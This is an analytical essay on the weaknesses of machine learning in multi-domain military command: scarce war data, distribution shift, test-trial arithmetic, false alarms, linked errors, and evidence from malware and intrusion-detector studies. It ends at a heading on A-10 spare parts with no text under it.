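# Pitfalls of machine learning in multi-domain military operations: data scarcity, brittleness and trust

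## Multi-domain operations and the uses of machine learning in them

Multi-domain operations combine land, sea, air, space and cyber capabilities toward one aim. The US Army set out the concept in 2018 with Russia and China in mind, and the NATO allies approved their own version in 2023. These operations place heavy demands on command and control, the people, processes and systems that commanders use to direct forces. Staffs must follow events in all five domains at once and decide quickly what each force should do next.

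Armed forces hope that machine learning will do part of that work. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, while conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Since at least 2017, defence researchers have warned about its weaknesses in war. Wars produce little usable training data, learned systems can fail when conditions change, and commanders may trust the results too much or too little.

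### One strike, many forces

The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, Operation Midnight Hammer, illustrates what a multi-domain operation has to coordinate. B-2 bombers left Missouri on a 36-hour mission, and tanker aircraft more than doubled the bombers' range, to over 13,000 miles, according to Air University's *AMC and AFGSC commanders recognize tanker support for Operation Midnight Hammer*. At about 5 p.m. Eastern time, just before the aircraft entered Iranian airspace, a submarine launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for enemy aircraft and missile batteries, and decoys added to the confusion. The lead B-2 dropped its first two bombs at about 6:40, according to a CBS News (2025) timeline. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also credited the US transport, cyber and space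 commands for their support.

Against an opponent with stronger air defences, the list would be longer. Satellites would have to find the radars, jammers would have to blind them, and missiles fired from the ground might have to destroy the launchers before any bomber came near. These steps must be closely timed, because the bombers will fly into working radars if the jamming starts ten minutes late, and the opponent will be warned of the attack if it starts ten minutes early.

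The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the sequence for such a fight in the Army's concept. Forces first penetrate the enemy's layered long-range defences, then "dis-integrate" them by disrupting or destroying enough of the parts that the whole stops working. Next they exploit the resulting freedom of movement, and finally they consolidate their gains and return to peacetime competition on better terms.

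### How the idea differs from joint operations

Armies, navies and air forces have long fought together in what are usually called "joint" operations. US doctrine calls an operation joint when elements of two or more military departments take part. An article from NRDC-ITA, a NATO corps headquarters in Italy, calls this "additive" because each service contributes what it has. The 1986 law behind the American system was meant to improve cooperation and reduce rivalry, not to create a new form of manoeuvre. The article describes multi-domain operations, by contrast, as a new form of manoeuvre made possible by digital technology.

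NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's concepts, instead distinguishes multi-domain operations by their inclusion of non-military assets. In its example, a NATO commander has found a fleeting target that threatens allied personnel but must confirm what it is before acting. A commercial satellite company supplies data in near real time, intelligence staff confirm and track the target, forces engage it, and the company stays connected for any follow-up. The definition that all the allies approved on 19 May 2023, quoted by JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, also describes military activities as "synchronized with non-military activities".

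The US Army uses the term "multi-domain operations" more loosely. Its *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) states that "All operations are multidomain operations", because even land units rely on satellite navigation and communications that they do not control. The term therefore does not identify a distinct kind of operation, and the difference from joint warfare is one of degree, in how many domains are involved, how closely they are linked and how fast operations proceed. That difference matters for machine learning because each added domain brings its own sensors, data formats and kinds of error.

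It also brings more links that an enemy can cut. The Congressional Research Service reports a 2024 critique that concepts of this kind are overconfident about technology, especially communications, since nearly all multi-domain operations assume that forces can stay connected. The Army answered that its wargames against strong opponents already assume denied and degraded communications. This reply shows that planners have thought about bad links, but software that depends on those links may still fail without them.

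### The programme to connect the forces

The main American effort to make these connections is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The Department of Defense, since rebranded the Department of War, set its goals in 2019 under the name JADC2 and added "Combined" in 2023 to include allies and partners. CJADC2 is a concept that guides many separate purchases and upgrades rather than a single system. The department requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025.

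GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the problem CJADC2 is meant to solve. In a typical operations centre, data arrive from several systems on several screens, and analysts retype what they need into another system. Staff call this "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 would replace it with integrated data that software can sort. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that this aim is now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document replaced it with 12 functions. They include tracking targets across domains and, most relevant here, generating courses of action (candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when) and selecting the best ones.

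Accounts of the programme's progress differ. In February 2024 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced that a "minimum viable" version existed (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later GAO found that the department still had no framework for measuring progress. The auditors did hear of gains. US Central Command credited data-sharing tools from one series of experiments with a tenfold rise in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. Officers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, thought that advanced AI might raise the number to 5,000. These figures measure throughput, and the larger one is only a hope. Neither measures how many targets were correctly identified, which is what the warnings are about.

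GAO also listed obstacles that directly affect machine learning, including overly restrictive classification and proprietary software interfaces. Data that one headquarters cannot share with another are also hard to combine into a training set. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) had already argued that the "grunt work" of tagging, storing and securing information must come before any use of AI in these operations.

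Pentagon leaders call their goal "decision advantage", meaning better-informed decisions, made faster than the enemy can. Some veterans doubt that more data will deliver it. "The all-seeing eye is a myth," the retired Army officer John Spencer told Navy Times in July 2026. Jon Macaskill, a former Navy SEAL commander, added that a leader's picture of the situation can diverge from reality in minutes.

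### What machine learning does in these operations

Recognising objects is the most familiar use, and it normally relies on supervised learning. People supply examples labelled with the right answer, such as aerial photographs with every tank marked. The program predicts a label, compares it with the correct one and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this until it can label photographs it has not seen before. Caine said in a speech covered in MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War* that some drones in Ukraine use computer vision of this general kind to keep flying toward a target after jamming has cut their satellite navigation or radio link.

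Sensor fusion combines several sources into one picture. A radar return, a video frame and a written report may refer to one ship or to three, and the software has to work out which. In September 2026, for example, the Pentagon asked industry for a tool that can show new data within five seconds, and preferably two, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). The tool must handle a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of about 5 gigabytes, and it must tell closely spaced objects apart when the data are degraded.

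Caine's example of success was the search for the two-person crew of an Army helicopter that crashed near Oman in June 2026. Staff used AI to turn a mass of data into a clear picture of the sea, and rescuers recovered both soldiers. This was a good result, but finding people who want to be found is an easier test than finding missile crews who are hiding.

Predictive maintenance applies supervised learning to sensor readings and repair records to estimate which part will fail and when. The same approach can be used for supply. A Defense Logistics Agency official said in October 2026 that some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver, so the agency wants forecasts that flag a shortage before it becomes urgent. Much of the work comes before the forecasting, and MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the agency was still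 trying to establish one authoritative source of data and resolve inconsistent practices.

To generate courses of action, researchers often use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives a reward for results its designers want, such as holding ground or avoiding losses, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most reward. Simulation gets round the shortage of real wars to learn from, but the system learns to win in the simulator, which differs from the real situation. Researchers call this difference the simulation gap, and a plan that exploits a quirk of the simulation may be worthless outside it.

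Large language models can also generate plans, a use the Air Force has explored in its DASH trials with human crews, and they are the obvious tool for summarising intelligence. They are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and with further training they can answer questions, condense reports and draft orders. US forces now have ready access to them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the department's GenAI.mil portal carries models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, while the Maven Smart System, its AI-powered command software, brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface.

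All of these can feed a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person makes. Such systems were a minor line of work until recently. CIMSEC's *Alexa, Write my OPORD* notes that they made up a small fraction of the Pentagon's 685 AI projects in 2021. The consequences of an error depend on the use. A bad maintenance forecast usually wastes money and time, and a later inspection may catch it, whereas a missed or invented target in a fused picture carries over into the plan based on that picture.

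### Where the warnings came from

The warnings predate most of these systems. In September 2017 Tien Pham, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, presented the laboratory's research gaps at a workshop on adversarial machine learning. *AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge* (Pham, 2017) describes a scenario in which the commander of a small team is in a crowded, contested city, far from a data centre and with poor communications, and has to estimate what the enemy is doing from whatever information is at hand.

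Pham sorted the gaps under three headings. The first, complex data, covered small samples, "dirty" data, heavy clutter, very different kinds of sources, and deception by the enemy. The second, limited resources, covered weak communications and tight limits on time and on the size, weight and power of computers. The third, generalisable and predictable AI, covered the need for explainable systems. In 2018 laboratory researchers explained that "predictable" meant users should know the limits of a system's performance and its failures should not be catastrophic.

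Pham argued that the Army should fund the work because nobody else was likely to do it. Universities and companies concentrated on problems with large datasets and ample computing power. The Army expected battlefields it could not know in advance, where a mismatch between training and deployment would have grave consequences. It therefore wanted methods that adapt from very few examples, learn to recognise new classes of object in the field and detect deception.

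A laboratory's research agenda is an argument for funding, and this one contained no measurements. It also came before the spread of large language models, which have a great deal of general knowledge from their initial training. Still, its claims were specific enough to check later.

*AI and ML in the multi-domain operations era: vision and pitfalls* (Baker, Al-Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for discussing what a desirable machine-enhanced army would look like. It argues that machine learning could reduce mistakes and tragedies by improving human control, and traces the pitfalls to the inherent uncertainty of military environments and complex systems.

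Complaints about data have continued. In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* (University of Turku), Vasankari (2026) examined computer vision, reinforcement learning, generative AI and other methods, and concluded that the data ecosystem is both the main constraint on military AI and its greatest opportunity.

### The warnings as testable claims

The warnings are hard to dispute or use when stated loosely, but each can be restated as a testable claim.

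The claim about data is that the records armed forces can obtain are too few, too poorly labelled or too quickly out of date to train a model that performs well enough on the task. Data are non-stationary when their patterns change over time, which makes older examples misleading. One test is to train a model on data from the early months of a conflict and measure its accuracy on later months. If the model stays accurate, the claim is wrong for that task.

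Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. In statistical terms, training examples come from one probability distribution, P, and the cases met in use come from another, Q, so a low error rate on P does not guarantee a low one on Q. Brittleness is one possible response to such a shift, in which performance drops sharply after a modest change in conditions. For example, a hypothetical target recogniser whose accuracy fell from 95 to 40 per cent in fog would be brittle, but one whose accuracy fell only to 90 per cent would not. Testers can therefore change one condition at a time, such as the terrain, the enemy's tactics or the quality of a sensor, and measure how steeply performance drops. They can also try adversarial inputs, which are data that an opponent has altered to cause an error.

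The third claim is that commanders will not achieve calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability at the task justifies. An officer with calibrated trust might accept a system's count of vehicles almost without checking but treat its guess about enemy intentions as one opinion among several. Officers can trust a system too much, accepting its output despite evidence against it (automation bias), or too little, ignoring good advice for months after seeing one embarrassing error. Experimenters can measure both errors by giving people a mixture of sound and faulty recommendations and counting how many faulty ones they accept and how many sound ones they reject.

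That experiment only works if somebody already knows how reliable the system is. The experimenter in a laboratory knows this because they decide which recommendations are faulty, but after conditions have shifted in a war, there may be no current estimate of its reliability to compare with an officer's trust.

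## The theoretical case: little data, changing conditions and linked errors

Estimating a system's reliability requires trials, and war provides few. Much of the theoretical case against relying on machine learning in command follows from that shortage by simple arithmetic. The rest concerns what happens when conditions change, and when one system's output becomes another's input.

### Few wars and many combinations

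Major wars between well-armed states are rare, and they differ in weapons, terrain and aims. Exercises supply some of the missing data, but participants follow safety rules and know that nobody will die if they guess wrong.

Opponents make the shortage worse. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that an adversary tries to conceal its most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with. Commanders therefore have the least data on the weapons they most need to know about. Data can also be lost through destruction. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns of a "survivor bias" in predictive maintenance, because a catastrophic failure often destroys the equipment along with its data. Battle records could have the same bias, since crews killed by an unknown missile cannot report on it.

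Other defence researchers soon repeated Pham's concerns about small samples and deception. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, added that both sides would keep changing tactics while a system was learning, and that few of its observations would have useful labels. In Britain, Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, also listed how to link forces across all five domains as an open research question. Both are position papers without experiments.

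Multi-domain operations also multiply the number of possible situations. Suppose each of the five domains can be in one of four conditions. Satellite links, for instance, might be working, intermittent, jammed or destroyed. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, possible situations. A force that staged one large exercise a week would need almost 20 years to try each one once. With five conditions per domain, there would be 3,125 situations.

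This overstates the difficulty if the domains act separately. A model that has learned what jamming does and what rough seas do may handle both together without having seen the pair. Testers can also cover every pairing of conditions from any two domains with 16 well-chosen situations, though these can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. But multi-domain planners count on effects that combine, such as a cyberattack that blinds a radar just as the aircraft arrive, so they have less reason than most to assume that the domains act separately.

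### What a few trials prove

Suppose a targeting aid completes 30 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 10%, the chance of 30 clean trials is about 4%, so testers can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. They cannot rule out much lower rates, because a system with a 5% failure rate has about a 21% chance of passing this test, and one with a 1% failure rate has a 74% chance.

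Drug-safety specialists face the same question when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They use the "rule of three", described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 30 cases, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If one trial fails, they need 473 trials in total.

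These calculations assume the testers knew nothing about the system beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to that assumption, writing, "It is better to be candid than conservative". They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the new trials with what the testers already had good reason to believe. If engineers can justify treating earlier evidence as equivalent to 270 clean trials, another 30 bring the limit down to about 1%. The objection is sound, and the Bayesian method helps most with equipment that changes slowly. Evidence from the last war deserves less weight if the enemy has since changed its weapons.

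Trials also have to resemble the cases that matter. Running a system 299 times on one range against one opposing team shows how it performs there. Repeating the test in all 1,024 situations would take 306,176 trials. Testers could instead draw 299 situations at random, but that would put an upper bound only on the average failure rate. A system that always failed in 10 of the 1,024 situations and never in the others would fail just under 1% of the time if all were equally likely, but an enemy who discovered those 10 could try to bring them about every time.

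### Three ways conditions change

A good test result is out of date once conditions change, but how much that matters depends on the kind of change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a research survey, distinguishes shifts in the inputs from shifts in what the inputs mean.

New inputs, or "covariate shift", are the simpler case. If a recogniser trained on images of tanks in the desert is used on tanks in snow, the images look different but the right answer is still "tank". Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. Engineers can reduce this problem considerably by collecting images from the new place, even unlabelled ones.

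Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is harder to detect. For example, columns of trucks moving at night might mean resupply for a year, until the enemy starts using them to prepare attacks. The images look the same, but the model's answer is now wrong. More images will not correct it unless someone finds out what the trucks were doing and relabels the examples.

An opponent who reacts to the model can cause either change on purpose. Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, describes how simple camouflage could make a target's signature differ from the one a model learned. A slightly different shade of paint on an aircraft might be enough. The opponent can also tamper with the training data, or use its weapons in unusual ways to confuse the classifier. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls such an opponent a "cognitive adversary", one whose explicit objective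 is to disrupt and defeat.

This makes the new distribution depend partly on the model itself. Unlike the weather, an opponent concentrates on the model's weak points. Retraining may fix the current weakness, but the opponent can then look for another. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies a civilian version of the problem, in which people change their behaviour in response to a model that makes decisions about them.

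Reacting is also difficult for the enemy, which must first learn what fools the model. A disguise that works against a camera may slow a vehicle down or leave its heat visible to another sensor. As a defence, Whitty proposes keeping a record of what an opponent could have observed, varying the equipment's appearance and retraining models as new data arrive. Whitty concedes that retraining may be hard to do in the time available during a battle.

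### A limit on the error after a shift

Learning theory gives a more exact account of what a shift can do. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as "target" or "no target". If P is again the distribution in training and Q the one in use, then for any model h in the class under consideration:

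error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error on fresh cases from P, which can be higher than its error on the examples it trained on. The second is half a distance between P and Q. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and half the distance is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models. If two recognisers disagree on 2% of desert images and 22% of snow images, and no other pair has a bigger gap, half the distance is 20 percentage points.

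The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any one model could achieve. If λ is 4% in the snow example and the fielded model has a 5% error in the desert, its error in snow can be at most 5% + 20% + 4%, or 29%.

The bound follows from three steps. On Q, the fielded model's error is at most the best shared model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. By the definition of the distance, that rate differs between Q and P by at most half the distance. On P, the rate of disagreement is at most the sum of the two models' error rates.

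Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate the distance without labels. Engineers train a classifier to tell whether an image comes from the old or the new setting. If it does little better than chance, the estimated distance is small for models of that class. A unit could do this with its first few days of images, before anyone had confirmed what they showed, though a small sample would make the estimate less certain.

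λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled images, because it depends on the right answers in the new setting. Suppose trucks make up 10% of the images in both settings and look identical in both, but in the first they are all harmless and in the second they all carry missiles. The distance between the settings is zero, so an estimate based on unlabelled images would not reveal the change. Yet a model that was perfect in the first setting is now wrong about every truck, an error of 10%. No model that sees only the images could be right in both settings, so λ is also 10%.

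Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with separate terms for the two kinds of change, "covariate shift" for new inputs and "posterior drift" for new relations. Both bounds treat the new distribution as fixed, so they would have to be recalculated after each move by an opponent who keeps reacting.

A bound of this kind gives only the maximum error, and a model's true error may be far lower. In the snow example, it could be 6%. If the three terms add up to more than 100%, the formula rules out no error rate. The formula therefore cannot show that a military model will fail, but it does show that someone has to check both how different the new cases look and whether the old answers still apply.

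The same paper offers a partial remedy. When a few labelled examples from the new setting are available, engineers can train the model on both old and new data and give the new examples extra weight. This reduces the harm from the mismatch but makes the model depend more on a small sample. The best balance depends on the distance between the two settings and on the number of old and new examples. In an experiment on classifying opinions in text, intermediate weights worked better than using only old data, using only new data, or weighting every example equally. For a military unit, a modest number of verified examples from the current campaign can therefore be worth collecting.

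### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can become much less useful when its targets are rare, even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 95% of the images that contain a target and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. If one image in 1,000 contains a target, a batch of 100,000 images has 100 with targets and 99,900 without. The detector flags 95 of the first group and 4,995 of the second, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are right.

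| Images containing a target | Correct alarms per 100,000 images | False alarms per 100,000 images | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

A detector whose alarms are 95% correct in a laboratory test with equal numbers of target and non-target images may give almost entirely false alarms over open country, where targets are much rarer. If one image in 1,000 contained a target, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half its alarms to be correct.

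The detector can still help if analysts check its alarms. They would have to check 5,090 images instead of 100,000, and would miss only five targets. The danger comes when a targeting system passes the alarms along as if each were 95% certain.

Adding a second sensor of the same accuracy can help a great deal if the two sensors make their errors independently. About 27% of the alarms that both raise will then be right, and with a third such sensor, 87% of the alarms that all three raise will be right. But if the false alarms come from decoys that fool every sensor in the same way, the extra sensors don't help.

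### When errors are linked

Multi-domain plans connect many steps. One system may detect a missile launcher, another identify it, a third choose a weapon, a fourth send the order and a fifth assess the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

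The steps are not independent if they share a cause of failure. The same jamming may cut both the sensor link and the order to the launcher, or one wrong map may cause errors in every program that uses it. Shared causes can raise the chance that a single chain of steps works, depending on how the failures overlap. The chain works 95% of the time if all five steps always fail on the same occasions, which is better than the independent figure, and 75% of the time if no two steps ever do.

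A backup sensor helps less when it shares the main sensor's blind spots. If two sensors each miss 5% of targets and their errors are independent, both will miss the same target only 0.25% of the time. If they share every blind spot, both will miss it 5% of the time, 20 times as often. Shared software creates a similar risk across a whole force. Ten units running the same flawed model may all misread a new decoy at once, which would be very unlikely if their systems were independent.

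Errors can also pass down the chain. Engineers often test each component with clean inputs, but in operation a component receives the previous one's output, which may be slightly wrong without counting as a failure. This is a distribution shift inside the system. If the first step stays at 95% and imperfect inputs lower each later step to 90%, a five-step chain succeeds only 62% of the time.

If people check between the steps and correct half the failures at each one, the reliability of the five-step chain rises from 77% to 88%. This assumes they have time to check and are willing to disagree with the machine, and automation bias can make them less willing. *Meaningful Human Command* recommends that people instead set the aims and delegate decisions about local execution, arguing that close human control of each action can make a force brittle and too slow. Delegation would remove some of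 the links between units, but units that run the same model would still share its errors.

### Scope and uncertainty

The arithmetic is little help in deciding which tasks to give a machine. Probasco and colleagues address that question for decision-support systems, starting with scope, or how clearly the developers have defined what the tool is for. One of their examples of a tool with a very narrow scope uses an image to work out which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. Testers can check its results against the actual terrain.

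Other tools have no clear limit on the tasks they are used for. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations in which a single chat program identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed courses of action and sent commands to a vehicle. They worry that a conversational "battle buddy" encourages operators to use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Even a very capable model can be untested on the task an officer gives it.

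They are also wary of prediction. Forecasters have abundant weather measurements and understand the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Data on human intentions are indirect and much scarcer. A model could learn from hundreds of past uprisings at most. A commander may have millions of social media posts about a country but very few examples of the event they want to predict.

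Military data are skewed as well as scarce. One unit may have poor communications and report its position late, while another floods the system with readings from a single sensor. Some adversaries hide better than others. A model trained on the resulting records could wrongly rate the best-observed area as the most active, and more records of the same kind would reinforce the error.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. An observer who has seen enough tosses of a fair coin can be almost sure that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move next to guessing an opponent's choice in rock-paper-scissors. This slightly overstates the uncertainty in most battles, because roads, fuel and ammunition limit what an enemy can do, and a model can learn those limits. But a sensible opponent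 still has a reason to be unpredictable within them.

They suggest that the wording of an output can make this clearer. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of predicting "a 90% chance of an uprising". That wording prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the current one. Their practical recommendations, such as certifying operators and units, follow from the same concerns.

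### Human planners also lack data

Officers have no more major wars to learn from than machines do. A record of 30 good decisions is no stronger evidence that a general is reliable than 30 trials without a failure would be for a program. Scarce data alone can't disqualify a decision-maker, because it would disqualify every human commander too.

The case for the officer therefore has to rest on something else, usually the ability to adapt. Whitty argues that a human operator is much easier to retrain for a new kind of input, while an algorithm may fail completely. Probasco and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence analysts, who can draw on a richer understanding of the context when observations are few. Neither source provides measurements to support its argument. Whitty's argument, from June 2022, fits older classifiers better than today's large language models, which can use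 a new fact typed into their instructions without retraining.

People differ from one another in a way that copies of a model do not, so a hundred officers will make a variety of mistakes, and some will notice the others' errors. This advantage is limited because officers who studied at the same staff college may share wrong ideas about the enemy. Still, the objection is right that a shortage of data does not by itself show that a machine is the worse choice. Only comparing people and machines on the same cases could show that.

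### Where physics helps

Some military tasks depend mainly on well-understood physical laws, and for these the shortage of data from wars matters much less. Engineers can simulate missiles, tanks, planes and ships, test the real equipment, and correct the simulation where the results differ. Probasco and colleagues accept this, and say that predictions such as the impact point of a ballistic missile deserve less suspicion. A simulator could generate a million missile flight paths as training data.

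The difficulty returns where outcomes depend on human choices. Physics can be used to predict a radar's range, but not whether the crew will switch it on. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, had been adequately validated. Synthetic data from an unvalidated model may only repeat its designers' assumptions. Many multi-domain tasks involve both physics and human choices, so a planning tool might calculate flight times very well but predict the enemy's response badly.

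### General models and unfamiliar tasks

The objection with the most new evidence is that general models have broad knowledge, which may let them do a new task with few or no examples. If so, the scarcity of military data matters less than the warnings of 2018 implied.

The puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) test this ability to learn something new. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by trial and error. The designers made each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

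The scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup and 38.3% with two additional settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

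In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories, so it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet considers such general settings fair if any customer can use them and the testers report them. The higher score is therefore a genuine result, but a gap of about 30 points also shows how much performance can depend on the software around a model. A military version that lost its working history when a link dropped might perform quite differently from the one that passed the test.

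These results refute the general claim that learned systems need many examples to handle an unfamiliar task. They do much less to reduce the number of trials needed to prove reliability. A model may learn a job from three examples, but unless testers have other good evidence, they still need 299 trials without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. False alarms also remain a problem when targets are rare.

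The 2010 bound also does not show how well such models will cope with a shift, so testers have to measure their performance. A more flexible class of models can make λ smaller, because it may include a model that does well in both settings. But it also contains more pairs of models whose predictions might differ in the new setting, which can make the distance larger and the bound too high to be useful.

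ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about deception. Nothing in its games changes until the player acts, and some games include an undo button. The designers do allow objects that seem to pursue goals, so a player may have to reason about something like an opponent. But the games are closed and deterministic, so a player who finds a rule can rely on it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers noted that the games do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

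An enemy commander can follow a rule for weeks in order to break it once, and can show a model false evidence that a plan is working. A model that learns quickly might recover from such a trick sooner, but it might also learn the false pattern sooner because it needs fewer examples. The ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show which is more likely. To find out, testers could let an opposing team watch the model play and then redesign the next level to defeat it.

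## What military records and cybersecurity datasets show

Cyber defenders already face opponents who study their detectors and change tactics to evade them. Defenders also keep timestamped records, which researchers can use to measure how quickly a trained model goes out of date. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Air Force, examined two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware.

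They found distribution shift in the datasets for both tasks, though it was easier to detect in some datasets than in others. They also found that training data must be recent as well as good, so distribution shift makes the shortage of data worse. If a network records 1,000 confirmed attacks a month and each stays useful for six months, its defenders never have more than 6,000 useful examples, which limits how well a detector can perform.

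Steier and colleagues recommend "segmentation" tests for any AI-based cybersecurity system. These tests typically train a model on early records and test it on later ones to measure how fast its performance decays. Engineers can use that rate to estimate the system's shelf life, which is how long it will last before it needs complete retraining. A detector that starts at 95% accuracy, loses one point a month and must stay above 90% has a shelf life of five months.

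### How malware detectors age

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, ran a large test of this kind. They collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught. A perfect score is 100. The detector that did best at the start had these average results:

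| Date of the test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Part of the fall in F1 may come from the dataset, because F1 depends on how common malware is, and malware samples were scarce in some later years. However, the share of malware missed, which is unaffected by how common malware is, rose from under 2% to 64%. False alarms became rarer over the same period, so an operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

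F1 fell by 38 points between the first two periods and by only 12 more in the third, so engineers who assumed a constant rate of decay would have misjudged how long the detector would remain useful. The loss also varies between datasets. On an older collection of Android apps, F1 for the same type of detector fell from 86 to 68 over a few years.

These scores may even overstate performance in practice. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three programs, but real defenders have to judge those doubtful cases too.

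### Moving a detector to another network

A detector can also fail when it is used on a different network from the one it was trained on. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained a standard detector on traffic from one research network and tested it on another. In one of their datasets, different machines had generated the attacks and the harmless traffic, so they suspected that the detector might learn to recognise equipment instead of attacks. One clue to the equipment was a counter in each packet that can indicate the sender's operating system.

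Without that counter, the detector scored an F1 of 99.7 on its home network but 5 on the other, where it missed 97% of attacks. Removing details of packet size as well slightly lowered the score on the other network. That score rose to 81 only when Atif and Ali removed three more features. The score on the home network stayed at 99.7 throughout, so testing there would not have revealed the failure or the later improvement.

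Even the 81 is probably too high, because Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by checking which worked best on the second network. That check required the right answers, which a unit taking over an unfamiliar network would not have.

On the second network, a small language model wrongly flagged 78% of harmless traffic, and its F1 was 15 points below the standard detector's. When attack traffic was altered to evade detection, however, the language model did better by about 17 points. Good performance under one kind of change may therefore not carry over to another.

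The size of a change also poorly predicts how much it harms performance. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026), a detector still scored an F1 of 82 when the timing of actions became more realistic and 83 on a larger dataset, but its F1 fell to 27 when domain-name lookups dominated the traffic.

### Spare parts for the A-10

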